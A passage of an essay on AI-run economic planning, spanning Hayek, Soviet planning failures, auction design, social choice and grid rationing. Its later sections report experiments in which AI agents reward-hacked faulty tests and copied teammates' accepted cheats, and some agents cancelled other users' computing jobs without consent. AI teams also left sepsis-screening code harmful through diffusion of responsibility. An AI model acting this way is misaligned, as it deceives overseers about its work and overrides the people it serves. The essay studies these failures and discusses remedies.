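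Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but they expect coordination to favour the centre when parts of a business depend heavily on one another. Neither side measures the coordination gain or local autonomy in a real industry, so the model does not show which effect is larger. Goldfarb's argument also depends on AI being widely available. If it is, a fair test of planning would compare a planner with AI to a market where everyone else has it too.

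Goldfarb also doubts, with good reason, that a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Walmart's headquarters can tell that it has stocked the wrong ice cream because shoppers leave it in the freezer or go to another shop. The prices Walmart pays its suppliers also reflect what other firms would pay for the same goods. A national planner that replaced all of these markets would need another way to find out what its output was worth.

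### Facts that exist only because people trade

AI does much less to weaken Hayek's fourth claim. Sandbu wants AI to learn about preferences and technology from the prices in vast numbers of transactions. Pirrong's main objection is that this data would disappear, because the transactions would not happen if AI decided who gets what.

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, has argued that big data may make it possible to "find the invisible hand of the market" and so to plan an economy, according to Conversable Economist. But much of Alibaba's data is itself the product of a market, because it comes from people buying things on the company's marketplaces. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* makes the same point about foundation models, which compress patterns from data that a market economy produced.

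Pirrong's objection is strongest against a planner that abolishes all trade, but even that planner would have some information. Its old records would stay useful for a while, and it could see which goods people took from the shelves and which ones they complained about. It would find it harder to learn what people would give up to get something. If flats are free, nearly everyone will ask for a bigger one, and the requests will not show who would go without a holiday to get it. A purchase shows this because the buyer could have spent the money on something else.

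Asking people directly would help only a little. Conversable Economist summarises the view that consumers do not know what they will choose until they face actual goods and prices, and that firms do not know their costs until they produce. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* goes further and argues that data can only partly replace the judgements people make when they act. That may be too strong, because people know some of their preferences in advance, and a model with years of someone's purchase records can often predict the rest. But those predictions need checking against real choices, especially as tastes and products change.

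### Products that do not exist yet

APG argues that demand often becomes visible only after someone has supplied the product. Its example is the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006. Even a complete record of purchases would not have shown demand for it. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) likewise argues that better computing cannot replace competition as a way of discovering things.

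Martinelli argues on philosophical grounds that AI cannot do this work. He distinguishes three kinds of agent. A speed camera acts when a car goes too fast. A chess program finds its own way to a goal that someone else has chosen. A person can also choose a new goal, such as leaving the office to walk by a lake. Martinelli thinks that entrepreneurs drive a market economy because they set new goals, whereas managers in a planned economy pursue only the goals in the plan. He expects AI to stay at the level of the chess program, and considers it reasonable to assume that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

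That assumption is the weakest part of his argument. AI has already solved mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades, so it can produce ideas that were not in its data. It also may not need to choose its own goals. Many entrepreneurs have a fixed goal, which is to make a profit, and a model told to find things people would pay for could propose thousands of new products.

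The greater difficulty is finding out which new ideas are any good. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but nobody knows how many people want a new phone until it goes on sale. Boettke and Giguère emphasise that entrepreneurs test their ideas this way and bear the losses when they are wrong. A planner could run trials too, but it would tend to fund the ideas that its own model rated highly, whereas Apple needed only its own managers and investors to believe in the iPhone.

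The Soviet Union had trouble developing new products and methods. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing for the IMF (2025), describes Zelenograd, a town on the edge of Moscow meant to become a Soviet Silicon Valley. It had plenty of scientific talent, but officials in Moscow controlled its work, while engineers in California moved between start-ups that were running many experiments at once. One town is not enough to show that central control caused the trouble, since Soviet computing had other problems too. Fernández Salguero's simulation can't show whether central planning hinders innovation either, because nobody in it can invent anything. Innovation appears only as a penalty in the scoring, and he recommends that future versions let both planners and firms search for new products and methods.

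### Whether keeping some markets would help

A planner could try to answer Pirrong by leaving some trade in place, as Cockshott and Cottrell's plan does for consumer goods. As Martinelli describes the plan, workers receive a certificate for each hour they work and spend their certificates on the goods they like. If coats sell out while hats pile up, the planning board makes more coats and fewer hats. The scheme could also answer Pirrong's doubt that AI could tell how much someone values free time compared with more goods, because people who were free to choose their hours would show this by how long they worked.

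This solves much of the problem. Calculating shadow prices requires someone to value the final goods, which consumers would now do with every purchase. A computer could then work out what each machine and material was worth. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued similarly in Hayek's time that consumers who value goods also value the means of producing them.

Hayek replied that this would follow only for a mind that also knew all the conditions of supply. In the example with energy and steel, for instance, the shadow price of energy capacity depended on how much steel the power stations used, which consumers' purchases would not reveal. The people who run the power stations know that figure, and may suspect they could manage with less steel. In a market, a firm that finds a way to use less steel can undercut its rivals, so its discovery affects prices even if it keeps the method secret. A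 planner without markets between firms would have to rely on meters, inspections and reports.

The planner could therefore learn from consumer markets what people want, which answers part of Pirrong's objection, but not what firms could do. It would learn much more if it also let firms trade with one another. But their bids would be informative only if the firms kept some of the gains and bore some of the losses, and the planner would give up each decision it left to them. Such a mixed system might work well, but it would no longer be the economy that Sandbu describes, in which AI takes over the role of prices.

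Even the markets that remained might become less informative. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand the agents. He expects this could make financial market prices harder to interpret, and he recommends separating markets so that some preserve a human fallback. His argument is theoretical and concerns finance. But if AI agents did most of the buying in a planner's remaining markets, the planner would need to know whether their purchases still reflected what people wanted.

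## When the parts of the system do not cooperate

Power station staff who know they could manage with less steel may not tell a planner, because an honest answer could mean less steel next year.

A coordination failure is a bad joint result that arises because each part of a system follows its own target or leaves the task to others. Unlike in cases of ignorance, somebody has the information needed for a good decision and could act on it, so collecting more data may not help.

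In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record of what a resource could handle, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of Gemini agents completed about five on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, but only to 5.5 when they gave all nine the same number. The agents requested the resource almost equally often in both cases, but the different numbers spread their choices within each group. Giving agents different numbers did not help with another model, Haiku, whose agents chose the same option in every condition.

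### Why Soviet factories hid what they could do

Soviet planners usually set a factory's target by taking what it had made the year before and adding a little. As Linz explains in *Ratchet Effect*, managers earned a bonus of 40 to 60% of a month's salary for meeting the target and a larger one for exceeding it. But exceeding it also raised the next target, without a matching increase in materials.

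Suppose a factory can make 110 tonnes a year, its target is 100, and planners always set the next target 2 tonnes above last year's output. A manager who makes 110 tonnes gets one large bonus, then faces a target of 112 that the factory can never meet. A manager who makes exactly the target gets a bonus six years running, as the target climbs from 100 to 110. The economy loses 30 tonnes over those years, while the planner's records show the factory improving steadily.

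Managers don't always gain by holding back. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (1987) shows mathematically that they understate capacity only under certain conditions, and that planners can use the ratchet to learn how fast average capacity is growing. In the example above, a manager who expected to change jobs within a year would do better to make all 110 tonnes.

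Managers also hoarded inputs. The state covered factories' losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint, so ordering too much cost a factory little. New machinery would eventually raise the factory's target, but only after a state committee had certified it, and by then the manager usually had another project under way. Factories kept spare materials for later or traded them unofficially for cash and favours. Hoarding made sense for each factory because deliveries were unreliable, but it could leave other factories short.

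Ministries did the same one level up. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research in the Stalin-era archives, reports that ministries often proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories. They also withheld information, citing national security. In 1933 Gosplan complained that the ministries' plans were too incomplete to use.

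Ministries were secretive partly in self-defence. Officials at every level could change a plan after approving it, and constantly did. In 1946 the minister of the aviation industry told a meeting that it was better to have one plan than to change it twenty times. Keeping details vague made a ministry harder to interfere with, so planners caused some of the secrecy themselves by never committing to leave a plan alone.

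An experiment at a chemical plant in Shchekino gives some idea of how much slack factories were hiding. A Soviet factory that cut its workforce normally lost the wages too, so it had no reason to let anyone go. In 1967 the authorities promised to hold the plant's wage fund at that year's level from 1968 to 1970, however many workers it employed. *The Shchekino Method* (Nealy, 2025) reports that within four years the plant had released 1,039 of its 6,800 workers, while output per worker had risen by 226%, according to the plant's director.

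Those figures probably overstate the slack. The plant rehired 501 of the released workers to fill its own vacancies, and some of the gains came from mechanisation. But once managers could keep the money they saved, the plant also cut lost working time from 1,276 hours a day in 1966 to 363 by the end of the experiment.

The promise has to be believable, though. In the 1980s Soviet reformers lengthened the plan period to five years to remove the pressure of the ratchet. Linz reports that this did not work, partly because bonuses still depended mainly on annual targets. An AI planner could follow a published rule for years, but factories would still have to trust the government not to rewrite it.

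### False reports that agree with one another

Some managers went beyond hiding capacity and reported goods that did not exist. The practice was common enough to have its own word, *pripiski*, meaning "add-ons". Harrison (2010) explains in *Forging Success* that a monthly shortfall of one percentage point could cost a factory director the bonus. Slightly overstating output could therefore be worth a lot to the director.

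Planners could not catch these lies by comparing reports when the supplier and the buyer had agreed on the same false figure. If a mill claimed to have delivered 500 tonnes of steel and the car factory recorded 450, a planner could see that one of them was wrong. But the buyer would notice the missing steel long before the planner did, so a supplier who lied needed the buyer to record 500 too. Managers had good reasons to agree, since they might need the same favour later.

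Punishment was harsh but inconsistent. After a secret decree in 1946, Soviet courts convicted 242 of the 249 people charged with this fraud between October 1946 and January 1947, and sentenced four people to death. Yet Communist Party investigators confirmed only 88 cases between 1943 and 1962. Superiors often protected offenders because the plan's success made superiors look better too, and colleagues and bosses retaliated against people who reported fraud.

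Larger lies could spread between regions. In the late 1950s the party chief of Riazan province promised enormous increases in meat deliveries, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, praised him in public. Other regions followed with promises of their own. Officials slaughtered breeding stock and horses, counted some deliveries twice and reported future deliveries as complete, and the scheme collapsed in 1961. (In the same period, inflated harvest reports helped to cause a famine in China.)

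Modern sensors would make it harder to report steel that was never made, and an AI could check each report against weighbridge readings, electricity bills and photographs. This would help more with false output than with hidden capacity, because a meter doesn't record how much more a furnace could have made with a better shift pattern. The factory's staff would also have AI to help them argue that the target was impossible.

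### Paying factories to tell the truth

Economists have looked for rules that give people no reason to lie. The best known is William Vickrey's, published in 1961. Suppose a planner has one machine, and two factories value it at 10 and 7. If the machine is free, both will exaggerate how much they value it. Under Vickrey's rule, the factory that reports the higher value gets the machine and pays the amount the other factory reported.

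| Reports (first, second) | Result | First factory's gain | Second factory's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7, both true | First pays 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 15 and 7 | First pays 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | Second pays 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 and 12 | Second pays 10 | 0 | −3 |
| 10 and 4 | First pays 4 | 6 | 0 |

Neither factory can gain by lying on its own. The first cannot lower its price, because the price depends only on what the second reports. The second can win only by paying 10 for a machine worth 7 to it.

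The rule extends to many goods and many factories. The planner chooses the plan with the highest total reported value, and each factory pays

(the most the others could get without it) − (what the others get in the chosen plan)

This is the cost that the factory's share imposes on everyone else, so it works much like a shadow price. A factory ends up with its own value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount it cannot influence. The planner looks for the plan with the highest total reported value, so if the factory reports honestly, the planner is looking for the plan that suits the factory best.

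*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by the economists Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom, explains why hardly anyone uses the full Vickrey auction. It describes a theorem that makes the auction's weaknesses hard to escape. Under weak assumptions, the auction is the only rule based on direct reports of value that makes honesty the best policy whatever others report, always finds the best allocation, and charges losers nothing.

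**Collusion.** In the last row of the table, the second factory understates its value and the first saves 3. The two could agree on this beforehand and split the saving.

Goods that are useful only together make collusion worse. Suppose a steelworks needs two machines and values the pair at 10, while two workshops want one each and value it at 2.5. The steelworks should get both. But if each workshop reports a value of 10, each gets a machine and pays nothing, because the others appear to lose nothing when it gets one. The economy loses 5. One owner could do the same by registering two workshops under different names, and AI agents could make false identities cheaper to run.

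Ausubel and Milgrom show that these weaknesses disappear when every bidder treats the goods as substitutes, meaning roughly that one can replace another. But much of industry depends on goods that must be used together, such as a furnace and the energy to run it.

**Budgets.** If the first factory has only 5 in its account, it cannot pay 7, however useful the machine would be. The state could lend it the money, but if the state also covers the factory's losses, the payment no longer discourages exaggeration, and the factory may as well claim the machine is worth 100. The rule works only if factories keep what they save and bear their own losses when they overspend. A planner would therefore have to give up the soft budgets that Soviet factories relied on.

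When goods are linked, a factory might value each package of them differently, and just 30 goods make more than a billion possible packages. To calculate what each winning factory owes, the planner must also work out the best plan again with that factory left out. If the planner settles for a nearly best plan, as it often must when choices are indivisible, the guarantee of honesty can fail because a factory may gain by lying to push the planner toward a different plan.

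Getting honest reports also costs the planner money when factories trade with one another. Suppose the factory that values the machine at 7 already owns it. To get both factories to report their values honestly, the planner charges the buyer 7 and pays the owner 10, so it has to cover the missing 3. Vickrey recognised this problem in his original article.

Other auctions avoid some of these difficulties. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) proposes one in which bidders choose their own packages and raise their offers in rounds. It works better when budgets are limited or would-be losers bid jointly, and it needs less information processing. But the paper's result that straightforward bidding is a stable strategy again applies when goods are substitutes.

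Even a perfect auction for this year's machines would not remove the ratchet effect. A factory that honestly reports that it values a machine highly also reveals how productive it is, and it will expect the planner to raise its targets next year. A planner could auction some scarce resources, such as spare rail capacity, but it has no general method for getting honest reports across a whole economy.

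### AI teams in which nobody checks the whole

A national AI system would probably consist of thousands of agents. Some would forecast demand or schedule freight for the planner, while others would act for firms and households. Recent experiments suggest that even the planner's own agents would not automatically cooperate, although they would have no salaries or careers to protect.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

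The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models and measured the share of cases the finished program caught.

Teams did worse than single agents, sometimes much worse. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or on one kind of team task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team elsewhere.

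The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did, but the difference fell to about 4 points when the researchers controlled for those three behaviours.

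This is good evidence for the explanation, but not conclusive. The model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped only some models. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The most effective remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team.

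The two measures seem to work differently. With a safety lead, teams tested the whole program and fixed what they found. The written requirements barely changed how often teams tested, but seem to have made each programmer more cautious. Similar measures also helped teams of agents writing consulting proposals, at least on the older model, where the gap was clearest.

In a national plan, one agent might forecast electricity demand while another schedules repairs to power stations. Both could do their jobs well and the country could still run short of power on a cold evening. Someone must be responsible for checking the combined result and have the authority to change either agent's work.

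### When every user has an agent

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person. Across 77 constructed scenarios in four settings, it compared separate agents with one coordinator acting for everybody.

One setting resembles a small planned economy. Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs, some of which matter more than others. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total.

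| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot talk | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams tended to stall. With Sonnet 5, about two-thirds of agents in teams of four acted during the night, but only a tenth did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents overstepped instead, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a planner who looked only at total output might reward it.

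A second setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents for urgent patients had to move routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed more often than the coordinator. But in 80% of the cases they missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. In 57%, the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted and still did not make the booking, so better information would not have been enough.

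In a third setting, agents acting as personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. An agent often placed the order before reading its messages. The relevant request had nearly always been sent to that agent, but it had reached its working context in only 47 to 67% of cases. When it had not, the final order honoured the request much less often.

The best remedy depended on the cause:

- For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.
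- For the clinic, they told agents to book urgent patients that day and to act on information from other callers. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though only the teams received these extra instructions.
- For group orders, they blocked the final purchase until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before, compared with 46% when they simply ran them again. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

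A lead helps when nobody is setting priorities, but it does little about unread messages. A national system would have both problems, and its operators would need to know which one they were dealing with.

The users in these experiments did not try to cheat the system. Real firms would instruct their agents to get as much as possible, and an agent that can write a thousand persuasive requests for steel would make the Soviet problem worse.

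### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report the fault, much as an honest Soviet manager with an impossible target had to miss the plan.

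When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of earlier work, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of agents in teams cheated before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepted any work that passed the visible tests.

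Cheating still spread between agents after a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. The rejected work still showed them how to pass the test. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut the share of agents who copied from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that difference may have arisen because certain problems led to more cheating throughout a network, but the experiments that changed only the shared record do not have this weakness.

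Early warnings reduced cheating. When one teammate had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for a cheat that the record had not labelled. A planner should therefore check work before accepting it and pass on warnings quickly.

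The results may not carry over directly to economic planning. Every task was a programming problem, the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. The models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The large networks worked on two problems, and all 3,055 agents given the second one followed the rule.

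Still, many of these agents cheated even though, unlike the officials in Riazan, they had no careers or bonuses to protect. Removing selfish motives would not be enough to prevent cheating if the system also set impossible targets and accepted false results.

### Whether one agent should serve everyone

One response is to replace the many agents with a single agent that acts for the whole country. Paliskara and colleagues' experiments support this. Coordinators outperformed ordinary teams in all four settings because one agent held every request and no agent could leave the work to another.

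But those coordinators served a few dozen people at most, and even the better one achieved only 64% of the possible value with the computing budget. A national system would have to serve millions of firms and households. If it divided the work among copies of itself, the copies would again form a team, and somebody would have to check their combined result.

A single agent would also depend on what people told it. In the experiments, researchers wrote the requests and set the true importance of each job. Merging the agents removes conflicts between them, but a real factory manager whose interests conflict with the plan could still tell the national agent that the furnace is at its limit when it is not.

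Another problem with centralizing every decision is that officials can avoid blame by passing choices upward. Stalin's subordinates did this even with trivial matters, and Gregory and Harrison describe a Politburo meeting in March 1932 with 171 items on its agenda. An AI could read the papers much faster than Stalin did, but officials would have the same reason to let it decide. They would then get less practice at making decisions, and one mistake by the AI could affect everybody.

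Users would also lose an advocate, because a household's own agent can object when the plan treats the household badly, while an agent serving everyone has to weigh that household against all the others. Separate agents also give a planner a second source of information. Stalin used Gosplan partly as such a source, since it did not have to meet production targets and so had less reason to lie about them.

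A better arrangement would probably keep separate agents and make one of them, or a person, responsible for the combined result. This coordinator would need authority to change the other agents' work, and a separate body should check the coordinator's reports. The platform could require agents to read their messages before committing resources, and accept work only after hidden tests have checked it.

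The lead would also need to know what to prioritize. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, agents competed to get software changes into a release before a deadline. Teams reached 97% of the best possible value once everyone knew the release manager's priorities and the lead had dropped the least important change. A country has no comparable set of priorities that everyone accepts.

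## Who decides what the system should aim for

Before a computer can plan for a country, someone has to turn the country's priorities into an objective function, the formula that scores outcomes.

Suppose an economy could use the same resources to make either a pair of jeans or 100 eggs. *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024) uses this choice to show how hard demand is to measure without money. Even with a perfect forecast of who would wear the jeans, who would eat the eggs and how long each would last, the planner would still have to decide which mattered more. A market settles this through prices, which give more weight to people with more money.

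Better AI improves the forecasts but doesn't supply the formula. In the energy and steel example, doubling the points for steel changed what the planner should build.

### Disagreements that data can settle

Two ministers arguing over hospitals and flats may disagree only about facts, such as how many lives a new ward would save. Data can settle that, and sometimes voting can too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each person is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. When each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The result would weaken if everyone asked the same AI model first, because their judgements would no longer be independent.

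The ministers might also accept every forecast and still disagree about whether five lives matter more than homes for a thousand families, and more data would not settle that. Most political arguments mix disagreements about forecasts with disagreements about values. One way to separate them is to ask each minister what forecast would change their mind. If no forecast would, the disagreement is about values.

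### When majorities run in a circle

Voting on values can fail even when everyone is honest and well informed. Suppose three groups of equal size each rank the options for spending some extra money.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Health | Housing | Defence |
| B | Housing | Defence | Health |
| C | Defence | Health | Housing |

Groups A and C prefer health to housing, so health wins that vote. Housing beats defence with the votes of A and B. But defence beats health with the votes of B and C. Whichever option the country chooses, two-thirds of its people would prefer one of the other two.

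If parliament votes in two rounds, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between health and housing, health wins and then loses to defence. If the first vote is between housing and defence, housing wins and then loses to health. The option left out of the first round always wins. An AI that knew all three rankings could not find a majority favourite, because there isn't one. If it also set the order of the votes, it would be choosing the winner.

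### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. He wanted one that turns people's rankings into a single ranking for society and meets five conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society's ranking.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society's ranking always follows.
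5. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and two people, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting breaks the second. A points system, which gives the most points to a voter's first choice and the fewest to her last, breaks the fifth. It also rewards dishonesty, because a voter can help her favourite by ranking its main rival last.

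Despite the theorem, some votes never end in a circle. If the options lie along one scale, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, an odd number of voters will always have a majority winner, which is the favourite of the voter in the middle. A vote on how much to spend on spare power stations might meet these conditions. Health, housing and defence do not form a natural scale, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to fitting one.

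### Comparing gains and losses

The standard response is to ask how much people gain or lose, which rankings don't show. For example, each group could score the options from 0 to 10.

| Group | Health | Housing | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 13 |

Housing now wins. But adding the scores assumes that a point means the same to every group. If the choice matters twice as much to group C as to the others, group C's scores should be doubled to 8, 0 and 20. The totals become 18 for health, 16 for housing and 23 for defence, so defence wins even though no group's preferences have changed.

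The economist Amartya Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person feels does not avoid Arrow's result unless the measurements can be compared between people. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning, but Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Sen's position seems more reasonable for large differences, since hardly anyone doubts that a broken leg is worse for one person than a missed bus is for another. An optimiser needs much finer comparisons. An AI could estimate how upset people would be from what they write or buy, but someone would have to decide how to put different people's distress on a common scale.

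Even people who agree on a scale must still decide how to use it. A utilitarian would add up everyone's gains and losses, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls would look first at whoever is worst off.

### Who loses power first

A grid operator can face the same choice with only minutes to decide. Suppose the operator must cut 100 MW for an hour, and two districts each use exactly that much. District X has 2,000 customers, mostly businesses, and loses €20,000 per megawatt-hour not supplied. District Y has 60,000 households and loses €6,000 per megawatt-hour.

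| Aim | What the operator cuts | Customers affected | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose the least money | Y for an hour | 60,000 | €600,000 |
| Affect the fewest people | X for an hour | 2,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Share the cut equally | Each for half an hour | 62,000, for half as long | €1,300,000 |

An optimiser could combine the first two aims by adding a fixed penalty for every hour a customer is without power. Cutting X instead of Y costs an extra €1.4 million but spares 58,000 customers, or about €24 per customer. The optimiser would therefore cut Y if the penalty were €23 and X if it were €25.

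This formula never makes rotation the single best answer, because rotation's score is always halfway between the scores of the other two options. An operator who wants to share the burden has to write that into the formula, for example by making the second half-hour without power count for more than the first. If the money figures measure what customers would pay to avoid a cut, poor districts will lose power more often because their residents can afford to pay less.

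Britain mostly rotates emergency power cuts. Under the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), each local network divides its unprotected customers into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and cuts them off in turn for about three hours. For short daily shortages, the next emergency starts with the block after the last one cut. Major hospitals, ambulance control centres and essential water works keep their supply. Some factories can also keep theirs if repeated cuts would cause damage worth at least 10% of the site's fixed assets or stop production for more than 12 hours.

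Households get no such protection. National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* explains that the rota includes even homes on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who may need extra help, and advises people who rely on medical equipment to make their own plan. This is probably partly because a site normally qualifies for protection only if it has its own circuit, or one that would keep few other customers connected.

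Sharing power cuts fairly also takes time. Britain's older emergency tools can disconnect up to 20% of demand almost at once, but they cut off the same customers each time. Ofgem's *Grid Code GC0176 Authority decision* (2026) added a faster form of rotation, which requires at least eight hours' warning so that local networks can rearrange their circuits. This rotation keeps four of the 18 blocks in reserve for sudden emergencies.

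China has usually cut power to industry before households, as Fortune (2021) reported during that year's shortages. During a heatwave in August 2022, Sichuan restricted power to industrial users in most of the province so that residents could run air conditioners, according to China Daily's *Sichuan cuts industrial power to support residents* (2022). In the example, Britain would rotate the cut between X and Y if it had enough warning, while China would probably start with X.

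In both countries, people chose the order before the shortage. European law requires such preparation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), a grid's defence plan must list its high-priority users and the terms for disconnecting them. But a list made in advance may not cover every shortage. Under the British code, if a severe shortage makes equal sharing impossible, local networks may have to use their own discretion, putting life and the prevention of disasters first. An AI running the grid would need instructions for that situation too.

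### Weights from parliament

A legislature could vote on the weights in the objective function, such as the €24 in the grid example. The weights would then be public, and voters could remove the legislators who chose them.

But few legislators could foresee the effects of their weights. A member who voted for €25 instead of €23 might not realise that she had moved a blackout from 60,000 homes to 2,000 businesses. It would be better to show parliament several finished plans, each made with different weights, much as Fernández Salguero scored his simulated economies under several sets of weights. Parliament would then see what it was choosing, but whoever chose and ordered the plans would gain some power over the result.

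### Planning by councils

Supporters of participatory planning want workers and consumers to draw up the plan themselves. In the economist Robin Hahnel's version, which Samothrakis describes, workers' councils propose what to produce, and a proposal is more likely to be accepted if its social benefits are high compared with its social costs. People who have to live with the plan would help shape it, and the discussions might change some minds.

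The biggest difficulty is time, because a national plan involves far more choices than most people could discuss after work. Those with free evenings would have the most influence. People could send AI agents to the meetings instead, but they would lose much of the benefit of discussing the plan with one another, and they would still need a way to value social benefits. Samothrakis also worries that councils may have little incentive to innovate without the right support and politics.

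He proposes drawing many members of the planning body by lot and limiting staff to temporary postings of five to seven years. He expects that anyone who controlled the body would have great influence over what the economy produces, and he wants to stop people from using the body to build a career in power.

### Aims learned from people's choices

An AI could also infer what people value from what they buy, watch or vote for, so nobody would have to write a formula. Inferring values from purchases would give rich people more influence, although a planner could correct for income.

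A planner can also change what people want, which is harder to correct for. Samothrakis argues that advertising and word of mouth create demand as well as revealing it. He quotes a story from the film-maker Adam Curtis, in which Gosplan's computers predicted in the 1980s that people would want stacked heels, but the shoes were out of fashion by the time the factories had their instructions. A modern AI would probably detect the change much sooner. But if it also recommended products, it could raise its score by persuading people to want whatever was easiest to make.

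### The model's own values

Instead of writing a formula, officials could ask a general-purpose model to make the country better off. The model would still produce a plan, because training leaves it with tendencies to favour some outcomes over others. No list of weights covers every case, and a model that has learned from a vast range of human writing might handle a new case more sensibly than a fixed rule would.

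The people living under the plan would never have agreed to the model's values. The company that trained the model would have shaped them, perhaps without knowing exactly how, and the next version might rank housing and defence differently. A citizen who dislikes a weight set in law can point to the number and campaign to change it. She could also ask the model about its priorities, but its answers might not match how it decides.

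### AI rules that people voted on

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried to keep their own preferences out of an AI by training it to win votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they had groups of four people play an investment game for real money. One player received 10 coins each round, and the others received between 2 and 10. Coins put into a common fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among the players. Each group tried two rules, then voted on which one to use for the end of the game.

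The AI designed its rule by practising on simulated players that imitated real ones. When real people voted, its rule beat all three standard alternatives:

| Alternative rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
| Players get back in proportion to the coins they put in | 60.8% |
| Players get back in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in | 54.5% |

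The AI's rule was closest to the last of these, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. When starting wealth was most unequal, it did not reliably beat that alternative.

The researchers also trained an AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal wealth, its rule favoured the poorer majority so heavily that the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Only 43% of voters preferred this rule to the first AI's.

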